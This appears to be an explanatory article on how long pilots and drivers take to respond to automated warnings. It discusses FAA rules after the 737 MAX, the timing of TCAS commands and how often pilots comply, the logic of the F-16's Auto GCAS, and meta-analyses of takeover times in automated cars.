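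The association also asked about a separate FAA rule that still contains a fixed time. It requires manufacturers to test an airliner's handling after the trim has moved for three seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the first trim movement lasted nine seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended that the FAA reconsider the three-second figure for automatic trim systems.

Neither the law nor the association's proposal states what share of pilots must respond in time. Without such a figure, two manufacturers could test the same pilots and set very different response thresholds, one at the median and the other at the 99th percentile. Demonstrating a high standard would also take hundreds of trials, as with alarms in a chemical plant.

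Congress addressed confusing alerts in a separate section, 44744. Since 27 December 2022, that section has barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless its alerting system helps the crew decide which problem to deal with first. Designs submitted before 27 December 2020 are exempt. The 737 MAX has its own requirements for safety enhancements, with deadlines counted from the certification of the 737-10, its largest version.

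The rule on response times has no such date. It takes effect the day after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of pilot-response assumptions. The act told the agency to begin that review within 30 days. Almost six years later, it is unclear whether the rule has taken effect. None of the proposed rules dated from early July to mid-September 2026 in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* concerns pilot response time. A broader proposal on airliner certification, which the FAA published in June 2026, aims to reduce costs and the number of exemptions. The act requires only the regulations that the FAA considers necessary to improve safety, so the duty to use realistic response times will never begin if the agency decides that none are necessary.

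## Collision avoidance: airline pilots follow a command, fighter jets recover by themselves

The 737 MAX pilots had to work out what was wrong before they could respond. A collision warning can spare pilots that step by telling them what to do. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft and commands the pilots to climb, descend or level off. It gives these commands 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the pilots usually carry them out themselves. Many American F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has less than a second left to act.

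### How TCAS times its commands

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It does not depend on air traffic control. An FAA booklet explains that TCAS measures danger in time instead of distance. It divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 25 seconds from their closest approach. TCAS calculates the time until they reach the same altitude in a similar way, and normally gives a warning only when both times are short enough. Two aircraft that converge very slowly could get close without meeting this test, so TCAS also applies minimum distances.

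The first warning, a traffic advisory, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. The second, a resolution advisory, is a command to change or hold the rate of climb or descent. TCAS chooses the command by predicting how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own aircraft climbed or descended. It assumes that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, with a gentle acceleration of 0.25 g, and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If TCAS later has to strengthen or reverse the command, it assumes a response within 2.5 seconds, at 0.35 g. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the version on airliners, the two systems coordinate so that they don't send both aircraft the same way.

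These assumptions are enough to work out the time available. An aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the command comes *T* seconds before the closest approach and the pilot starts *r* seconds after it, the aircraft will have moved up or down by about

*h* = 25(*T* − *r*) − 39 feet

so each second of delay costs 25 feet. In the table, the first three columns of figures are the FAA's. The last comes from this formula and assumes that the two aircraft would otherwise meet at the same altitude and that only one of them moves.

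| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Command (seconds before closest approach) | Vertical separation sought (feet) | Latest start (seconds after command) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 | 1.4 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 | 6.4 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 | 9.4 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 | 12.4 |
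| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 | 9.4 |

Above 2,350 feet, a pilot who takes the assumed 5 seconds to respond has a margin of 1.4 to 7.4 seconds. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet, the same pilot moves the aircraft only about 210 feet. Reaching 300 feet of separation then requires the other aircraft to move too, or the two to start at different altitudes.

Five seconds is a more plausible assumption here than Boeing's four seconds was for MCAS, because the traffic advisory usually gives pilots 10 to 15 seconds to prepare and they can follow the command without diagnosing the problem. Below 1,000 feet, however, TCAS gives only the traffic advisory, not the command. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's pilots had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but no command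 to climb.

TCAS could give pilots more time by warning them earlier, but it would then warn them more often about aircraft that were never going to collide. By the early 1970s, manufacturers had tested several collision avoidance systems. The systems worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would set off too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports.

### How often pilots follow the command

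Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, checked the assumption against 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. Both work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic in Europe. Of the 1,176 first commands that lasted at least 8 seconds, they could assess 1,032. They compared each aircraft's rate of climb or descent with the commanded rate 8, 12 and 16 seconds after the command.

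| Seconds after command | Commands assessed | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 4% |
| 12 | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 16 | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

The 8-second test is slightly unfair, because a pilot who starts after exactly 5 seconds and then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the commanded rate will fail it. "Opposite" is also too harsh a label for many of these responses, because it includes pilots who were climbing when the command to level off arrived and had not finished levelling off. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which gave pilots credit for changing their vertical speed as quickly as the standard response requires. Of 894 commands judged this way, pilots were following 55% after 8 seconds. They had responded too weakly to 31% and not at all to 9%. Only 1% of the responses were in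 the wrong direction.

Four seconds later, the share of pilots complying was 54%. It would have been much higher if the pilots had merely been slow. The clearest case is the commands to climb. Eight seconds after 148 of these commands, 35 pilots had not responded. For 13 of them, the command ended within the next 4 seconds. Of the other 22, 20 still had not responded at 12 seconds and two were going the wrong way. In the NRC's terms, most of this failure counts toward the chance of error rather than the chance of lateness, so a longer warning would do little to reduce it.

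Some pilots may have had a reason to wait. About 65% of the 1,176 commands were to level off. TCAS typically gives this command when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet beyond. The pilot already plans to level off, but TCAS does not have that information. In one case the pilot complied more than 20 seconds after the command, and the two aircraft still passed 952 feet apart vertically. A pilot who has seen several such commands may start to treat them as false alarms.

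Ignoring a command to climb or descend is more dangerous. Among the closest encounters, pilots who followed a command to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet. The average was 295 feet for those who responded too weakly and 60 feet for those who went the wrong way. These averages come from only four, twelve and two encounters, but they fall in the expected order.

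The radar data were updated only every 4 seconds, so the timing of each response is approximate. The study did not cover the pilots' reasons. An earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, reported by Fortune (2015), found that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. Michalski and Drozdowski had only about 30 follow-up commands that called for a stronger or reversed manoeuvre, and pilots failed to follow more than half of them. TCAS assumes pilots will respond to these commands in half the usual time.

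### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo jet and a Russian-built charter airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller had noticed the conflict late and told the charter crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the charter crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The charter crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

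More than half a minute passed between the TCAS commands and the collision, so the crews had far longer than the 5 seconds assumed for a pilot's response. The charter crew responded promptly, but to the controller's instruction instead of the TCAS command. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when its command conflicts with a controller's instruction.

The designers also changed the TCAS II software so that version 7.1 can reverse its commands in more situations than before when one aircraft moves against its command and the two end up both climbing or both descending. At Überlingen, it could have told the cargo crew to climb. The change makes TCAS less dependent on both crews obeying the first command, but a reversal comes late in the encounter, and the pilot must abandon one manoeuvre and start the opposite one within 2.5 seconds.

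### Letting the autopilot follow the command

Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot, and European regulators certified the arrangement for the A380 in 2009. According to IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, the aircraft can respond to the command by itself and return to its previous altitude once the danger has passed. This avoids responses that are too strong or in the wrong direction. Pilots who prefer to fly the manoeuvre themselves get guidance on their displays.

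The connection removes most of the pilot's response time. If the autopilot starts after 1 second instead of 5, the aircraft gains another 100 feet of separation by the closest approach. TCAS could instead give the command 4 seconds later and achieve the same separation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, studied extending automatic responses to every type of aircraft with TCAS and shortening the warning time. A later command would probably reduce false alarms, because more aircraft would already have levelled off. But it would be safe only while the autopilot was engaged, since a pilot flying by hand would still need the 5 seconds.

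An automatic response also helps when pilots would not have followed the command at all, which the European data suggest is the larger problem. At Überlingen, an autopilot connected to TCAS would have started the charter aircraft climbing, although the crew could still have disconnected it to obey the controller. Michalski and Drozdowski's results do not show how much this connection helps in practice, because they group aircraft by family and not by whether they had it.

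### How Auto GCAS finds the last moment to recover

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Engineers fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems over the years, but the accident rate did not change. A tight turn can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot pass out, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Conscious pilots received so many early warnings that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

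Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates what would happen if it started a recovery now. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the steps:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, along with its weight, configuration and available thrust.
2. It predicts the recovery path. The aircraft continues for a moment while the controls respond, rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs away.
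3. It scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point in each band of distance. This turns the landscape into a simple profile.
4. It compares the recovery path with the profile, allowing for errors in the prediction and the map and for a minimum clearance.
5. If the path would no longer clear the terrain after any further delay, the computer checks that its data are sound and commands the recovery.

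The pilot sees arrows converging on the display and hears a warning just before the system acts. A conscious pilot can help by pulling harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g. Once the aircraft is safe, the system returns control to the pilot.

Skoog calls the time left before a recovery would be too late the available reaction time. It is the time available, measured from the present moment. To see why it is more useful than altitude, suppose that an aircraft is diving at speed *v* and angle *θ*, and that it pulls up at *n* g without changing speed. The height it loses while pulling out is

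height lost = (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *θ*)/(*n* − 1)]

A jet pulling out at 800 feet a second and 5 g loses about 170 feet from a 15-degree dive and 1,410 feet from a 45-degree dive. The steeper dive also loses height faster before the pull-out, at 566 feet a second instead of 207. At 2,000 feet above the ground, the pilot in the shallow dive has nearly 9 seconds left to act and the pilot in the steep dive has about one. A warning set at a fixed altitude would therefore come far too early for the shallow dive or too late for the steep one. The example leaves out the time needed to roll wings level and build up the pull, which would leave both pilots less time to act.

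### How close test pilots were willing to go

To make the system act at the right moment, the designers needed to know how late a pilot might choose to pull up. Test pilots flew at the ground at many different dive and bank angles. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. This is almost certainly the available reaction time, though the magazine describes it as time from impact, because an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact in the 45-degree dive is about 850 feet up and needs 1,410 feet to pull out.

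Skoog says the testers approached this limit gradually, simulating every run first and starting with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. For runs that recreated typical accidents, they reduced it to 3, then 2, then 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew reached the limit of their comfort. Staff in a ground control room watched the flight and could call for the crew to abort.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes developing the criteria for a nuisance activation by using a recovery that pilots start with a button. If a pilot would willingly continue past the point where the automatic system acts, the system has acted too early.

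The team set Auto GCAS to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left. In the 45-degree dive, a pilot who goes down to the 1.5-second limit pulls up at about 2,250 feet, and the system acts below about 1,860 feet. A pilot who is still diving about 400 feet below the point where test pilots wanted to pull up probably doesn't plan to pull up, so the computer does not need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at a target. Test pilots probably accept smaller margins than most pilots do, so a system that does not interfere with them should seldom interfere with other pilots.

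The system's threshold is also well below the roughly 1.5 seconds a surprised driver needs to brake. A pilot who notices the ground with 0.5 seconds left has almost no chance of understanding the danger, choosing a direction and starting the pull in time.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Skoog describes the first requirement as manoeuvring only when there is reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source version of the software, gives an example. A pull-up that starts from a false attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground, so the system switches itself off if it cannot confirm the aircraft's attitude, whereas the original MCAS had no such protection.

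The pilot's freedom ranks above the pilot's life because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it can't save anyone when it is off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive warnings as the main limitation of existing systems, since pilots quickly learned to tune them out. For example, a system that prevents 98% of crashes when it is on would prevent only about 69% if pilots switched it off on 30% of flights and the danger were the same on every flight. A system that acts later and stays on would prevent far more crashes, even if it stopped only 90% of them.

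A false intervention can also be dangerous, because a sudden 5 g pull could distract or disorient the pilot, or carry the aircraft into the path of another. This makes it less clear that the ranking puts convenience ahead of safety.

Pilots also wanted to keep final authority over the aircraft. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team at first let the pilot override Auto GCAS at any time, but extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. Pilots can still switch off the version on the F-16.

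### Aircraft and pilots saved

The flight tests of the F-16 system lasted more than 141 hours and included over 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson AFB. On the last flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dust from the desert floor, and the system never intervened without cause.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. According to the undated official count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has since saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, one more of each than in AFRL's earlier count. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. It gives no matching count of how often the system has taken control needlessly in service.

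In one case, a student pilot passed out from the force of a turn while the instructor watched from another aircraft, with no way to fly the student's F-16. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the student was less than four seconds from death when the jet rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g.

Popular Science describes two other cases in which the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 1,000 feet a second needs about 3,660 feet to pull out, so even at 4,000 feet the pilot would have only 0.4 seconds left to start the recovery. Both pilots regained consciousness during the recovery and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have acted too late without the system.

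People who run a safety system have an interest in counting saves generously, and in any single case it is hard to know what would have happened without the machine. Here the late threshold makes the count more believable. A pilot might recover without help with 10 seconds left before a crash, but an unconscious pilot with half a second left is very unlikely to.

### Why airliners need an earlier warning

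Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS gives its command 25 seconds before the closest approach. It has to allow 5 of those seconds for the pilot to respond. Even with an instant response, an airliner following the standard manoeuvre would need about 15.6 seconds to move 350 feet, while an F-16 that pulls 5 g from level flight climbs that far in about 2.3 seconds. Automating the airliner's response would save a few seconds, but the airliner would still have to start its manoeuvre much earlier than a fighter would.

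Starting early makes TCAS more likely to be wrong, because the other aircraft may turn, climb or level off in the meantime. Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, which doesn't move, and only has to predict the path of one aircraft over a few seconds. It can therefore wait until a crash is nearly certain before it acts, while TCAS often gives commands to aircraft that would have missed each other.

Two fighters on a collision course can wait longer than two airliners before manoeuvring. Air Force Magazine describes a version of the ground-recovery system that AFRL developed to prevent mid-air collisions. The aircraft exchange possible escape manoeuvres by radio, select a pair that will keep them apart, and carry them out at the last possible moment. The ground system always pulls up, but this version has nine manoeuvres because pulling up might cause the collision. So the threshold can be late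 when the aircraft are agile and each computer has the other's planned manoeuvre.

Light aircraft are less agile than fighters, so their automatic systems must act earlier. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), written for the FAA, draws on 53 test flights to work out how regulators could approve Auto GCAS for small private aircraft. Certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so the system considers several escape routes, including climbing turns, instead of only a straight pull-up, to keep false interventions rare. LeClair and colleagues judged it acceptable for the system to act when an unaware and disoriented pilot has 4 to 10 seconds left. An alert pilot could often still recover in that time, so false interventions are harder to avoid than on an F-16.

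They propose that the system should fail less often than an average pilot would from the same point. If 1 pilot in 1,000 would crash from there, the system must fail less than once in 1,000 times. The required reliability therefore depends on the threshold. Most pilots would recover with 8 seconds left, so the system has to be very reliable to improve on them. With half a second left, almost none would, and even a system that worked only half the time would save lives. LeClair and colleagues add that designers must also count the crashes that the system causes, even when the threshold is late.

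### When the pilot does not respond

If a pilot falls ill in level flight, the aircraft may have many minutes before it is in danger, so a machine can display a prompt and wait for an answer before it takes over. A system with half a second to act cannot do this. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which LeClair and colleagues cite as a precedent for automatic engagement, can start by itself or when a passenger presses a button. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself on the radio, lands and stops the aircraft.

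In December 2025 the system completed its first landing in a real emergency, in a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. It started automatically after the aircraft lost cabin pressure, which can make pilots pass out. According to the company that operated the aircraft, the two pilots had put on oxygen masks, remained conscious, and chose to leave the system in control.

The system had taken over from two people who could still fly, but this mattered little because they had plenty of time to switch it off and take back control. When the threshold is measured in minutes, the system can take over on weaker evidence that the pilot is incapacitated, provided a healthy pilot can easily cancel it.

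## Drivers of automated cars: how long they take to resume control

A driver who is already steering, usually with eyes on the road and a foot near the pedals, needs roughly 0.7 to 1.5 seconds to start braking, depending on how surprising the danger is. The driver of an automated car may be reading a message with both hands on a phone when the car signals them to take over.

How much attention drivers must pay depends on the level of automation, which the engineering body SAE International grades from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. A Level 4 car can stop safely by itself if nobody responds, so research on driver takeover time mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3.

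### What a takeover experiment measures

In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. The car then issues a takeover request, often because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane. Researchers record when the driver looks up, touches the wheel, and first steers or brakes on purpose. Many treat steering or braking as deliberate once the wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel.

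*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) timed each step of resuming control on a Swedish test track. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car so that it seemed to drive itself. After half an hour, 33 Volvo employees received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. To switch the automation off, they had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds.

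| Step | Mean with 9 seconds' warning (seconds) | Mean with 18 seconds' warning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the display | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hand on the wheel | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| First look at the road | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Automation off | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Eyes on the road until passing the obstacle | 5.7 | 9.3 |

Two drivers failed to switch off the automation on their first attempt because they missed the buttons or let go too soon. A third was using a phone and a notebook with both feet up on the seat, and had to put everything away before taking control.

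Takeover time depends on when the researcher stops the clock, so the same drivers could have a time of 2.7 seconds or nearly 5. The international standard ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in different ways. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists one experiment in which drivers reading a magazine looked back at the road after about 1.4 seconds but took 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to get their hands on the wheel.

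Under any of these definitions, takeover time is only part of the time needed, because the driver still has to brake or change lanes.

### The average of 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 mean or median takeover times, mostly measured up to the driver's first steering or braking. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, over a second more than a surprised driver needs to brake in an ordinary car.

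Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which shows more clearly what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no task* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 |
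| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a device delays drivers far more than looking at one, because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although older people have slower reflexes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

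The study also includes a statistical model in which the effects multiply. It predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task with free hands, hears an urgent request and has no other traffic to consider. A handheld device multiplies this time by 1.26, other road users by 1.20, and a situation with no urgency by 1.59. With all three, the predicted time is about 5.2 seconds.

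The ratio of the mean to the median gives a rough estimate of the spread in takeover times. In the studies that reported both, the ratio was about 1.12, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.48 if takeover times are lognormal. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median would then be 2.4 seconds, and 1 driver in 100 would take longer than 7.4 seconds.

The real distribution of takeover times probably has a longer tail than the recorded one, because researchers had no takeover time to record for drivers who never reacted and left them out of the average. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to choose a safe time budget.

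### Drivers take longer when they have longer

The largest difficulty in using these figures is that takeover time depends on the time budget. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), reviewed 25 studies and found these averages for the four most common budgets:

| Time budget (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Time left (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
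| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 |

In another experiment, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average to resume control. A designer who looked at only one result might conclude that people need 20 seconds to take over, based on this experiment, or that two seconds is plenty, based on the first row.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by separating how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors, adjust their seat and look at the traffic before they take over, so the 19.8 seconds includes a lot of time beyond the minimum they need. The 1.14 seconds can't be assumed to be enough time for a safe takeover, because drivers under that much pressure may have skipped necessary checks.

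Eriksson and Stanton also ran an experiment in which drivers did not have to take over urgently. According to the cars.com article *Drivers slower to take over in automated cars*, 26 people used a simulator of motorway driving at 70 mph, and in one condition they read *National Geographic* while the car drove. Drivers busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton criticised designers for relying on means and medians.

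Estimates differ on how much longer drivers take to resume control when they have more time. In the table, each extra second of available time adds about 0.48 seconds to takeover time. An earlier literature review cited by Pipkorn and colleagues put the increase at 0.27 seconds. Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the technical university in Athens. The equation in Sekadakis's doctoral work, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, gives a newer estimate of only 0.11 seconds.

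Part of the disagreement probably arises because studies with short budgets differ in other ways too. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found shorter takeover times in simpler experiments. Comparisons within one experiment avoid this problem, and several show that the budget has a small effect on takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists one in which the average takeover time rose only from 1.75 to 1.79 seconds when the budget rose from 4 to 7 seconds. In another, budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds gave averages of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds.

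By any of these estimates, giving drivers more time is worthwhile. An extra second of time budget adds between 0.11 and 0.48 seconds to takeover time, so the driver gains at least half a second to carry out the manoeuvre.

The Athens equation also contradicts some of the older results. In the equation, urgent requests are associated with takeover times 2.3 seconds longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made drivers faster. Heavier traffic is associated with shorter times instead of longer ones. The results for urgency may differ because Zhang and colleagues defined it partly by the time budget, while the Athens equation treats the two separately. Once the budget is held constant, "urgent" may mostly identify events that are harder to deal with. The equation also has ten terms based on only 51 studies, so the individual effects may be unreliable.

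In Pipkorn and colleagues' study, drivers took almost the same time to switch off the automation whether they were 9 or 18 seconds from the obstacle. But in both cases, the display gave them six seconds to do it and showed the time remaining. Drivers may respond to a displayed deadline even when they have much longer before they reach the obstacle.

### A fast takeover can be a poor one

A driver can take the wheel quickly and still leave the lane by mistake. Favaro and colleagues tested 40 people in a simulator whose automation switched off in an S-shaped bend without advance warning. Drivers unintentionally left their lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one of the drivers described their takeover as successful.

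Drivers controlled the car less well at higher speed. Its furthest drift from the centre of the lane averaged 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph. Most drivers first steered and accelerated instead of braking, and about a third of them later remembered braking. Asking drivers how well a takeover went is therefore a poor way to judge a time budget.

Short warnings also lead to rougher driving. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers had 5 or 7 seconds to respond. Some left their lane or steered late, and their braking and steering forces were up to two or three times those of people driving manually.

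On the Swedish test track, the obstacle was an inflatable car hidden behind another vehicle. That vehicle swerved away about three seconds before the driver would have hit the obstacle. The request to take over came at least six seconds before the swerve, so drivers had time to prepare before they had to react. None of the 33 drivers crashed. Those with 9 seconds' warning swerved about 1.6 times as hard as those with 18. A third group, who had steered throughout with only their speed automated, fell between the two.

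In an earlier experiment with the same obstacle, by contrast, drivers supervised an almost perfect Level 2 system for half an hour and received no warning, and about a third of them hit the obstacle. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it. They had been told to supervise, so in principle they were more ready than someone reading a magazine. A clear request to take over may matter more than a second or two of extra time, because it tells drivers that the car will not act for them.

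The 33 successful takeovers are encouraging, but they would not be surprising even if 8% of drivers crashed in such conditions. Other experiments provide little evidence about crash rates, since only eight of the 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported them. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations also make people respond quickly, so this does not show that responding quickly causes crashes.

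In a more direct test, Sekadakis's own simulator experiment compared an ordinary display with one that combined visual signals, sound and vibration and adapted its feedback to the driver. With the second display, drivers noticed the takeover request sooner and had fewer near-collisions, but they took longer to complete the takeover, so a test based on takeover time alone would have rated the safer display worse.

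### How much time drivers need after taking over

Liang and colleagues define the takeover buffer as the time left after the driver has taken over. They cite an experiment that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. Adding 4 seconds to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a time budget of 6.7 seconds. Adding it to 7.4 seconds, the takeover time that 1 driver in 100 exceeds, gives 11.4 seconds.

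Liang and colleagues also subtracted the typical takeover time from the time budget recommended in each of ten studies. The difference, or buffer, ranged from about 4 to 12 seconds and averaged 6, and they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. But in eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds cannot show whether 10 would be better. The average buffer therefore partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test.

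A time budget can also be too long. Drivers who get a takeover request long before they can see a reason for it may treat it as a false alarm, as pilots may do with early collision warnings. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. In another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows, peak, and then slowly decline. The position of the peak would probably depend on whether researchers measure safety, comfort or both.

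### Sleepy drivers

Automation removes much of what keeps a driver awake. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong tendency to fall asleep, from fatigue, which can come from hard mental work or from long, monotonous monitoring. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy, but either condition can slow the return to driving.

There is little evidence on how much drowsiness or long periods of automated driving impair drivers' ability to resume control. The 1.19 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers with closed eyes comes from five or fewer studies, and those drivers were not necessarily asleep. Most studies did not record drowsiness, so Zhang and colleagues could not include it in their main analysis. Favaro and colleagues found no steady decline in performance the longer the automation had been on, but their test drives lasted 30 minutes at most, so the result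 may not hold for a two-hour motorway journey at night.

An average delay is also the wrong measure for a driver who is asleep. In a hypothetical example, 1 driver in 500 is asleep when the request comes and does not wake in time, while the other drivers' response times follow the lognormal distribution estimated above. With a 10-second budget, about 3.6 drivers in 1,000 fail to respond in time. With 15 seconds, 2.1 in 1,000 fail, almost all of them asleep. Even with a minute, 2 in 1,000 would still fail.

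To do better, the car has to detect that the driver is falling asleep and wake them before they need to take over, or be able to stop safely without them.

### Test drivers on real roads

Almost all the studies in Zhang and colleagues' review used simulators, and only five used real cars. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may feel less pressure to hurry. In a comparison that Favaro and colleagues list, drivers took 4.56 seconds in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a real Tesla. Zhang and colleagues consider simulators less trustworthy for measuring exact times than for showing what speeds up or slows down drivers' responses.

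Companies testing automated cars have much more experience on public roads. California makes them report every disengagement, when the automation switches off and a person takes over. In the early years they also had to report how long the person took to do so, and *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) analysed the times for 2015 to 2017.

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 disengagements from four manufacturers. The average takeover time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds at another, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. A simple average of the four manufacturers' figures would be at least 1.4 seconds, so the overall average must give more weight to manufacturers that reported more cases. Some companies reported only that the driver took less than a second.

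The overall average is less than half the 2.72 seconds from the experiments, but this does not show that ordinary drivers would be faster on real roads. The test drivers were paid to watch the road and expected the automation to fail. They did not play games or hold phones, and many had taken over dozens of times before.

Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a takeover time of about 1.5 seconds for a Level 2 driver with no visual task in an urgent situation. Practice shortens takeover times further, so 1.14 seconds is about what one would expect from an attentive professional. The road data therefore fit the experiments reasonably well, but they describe a different job from that of a Level 3 car's owner.

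Volunteers in experiments are better prepared than most owners would be. The drivers in Pipkorn and colleagues' study practised switching the automation on and off several times beforehand and were told to expect requests to resume control. An owner may use the automation for months before getting the first request.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

Since drivers differ so much, Liang and colleagues argue against giving everyone the same budget. They propose that the car should estimate how long its driver will take and add a buffer:

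time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

A driver who is watching the road with both hands free would be asked to take over later than one who is typing on a phone. This would spare attentive drivers needless early requests and give distracted ones more time. A fixed legal period, such as the ten seconds in UN rules, is the same for both.

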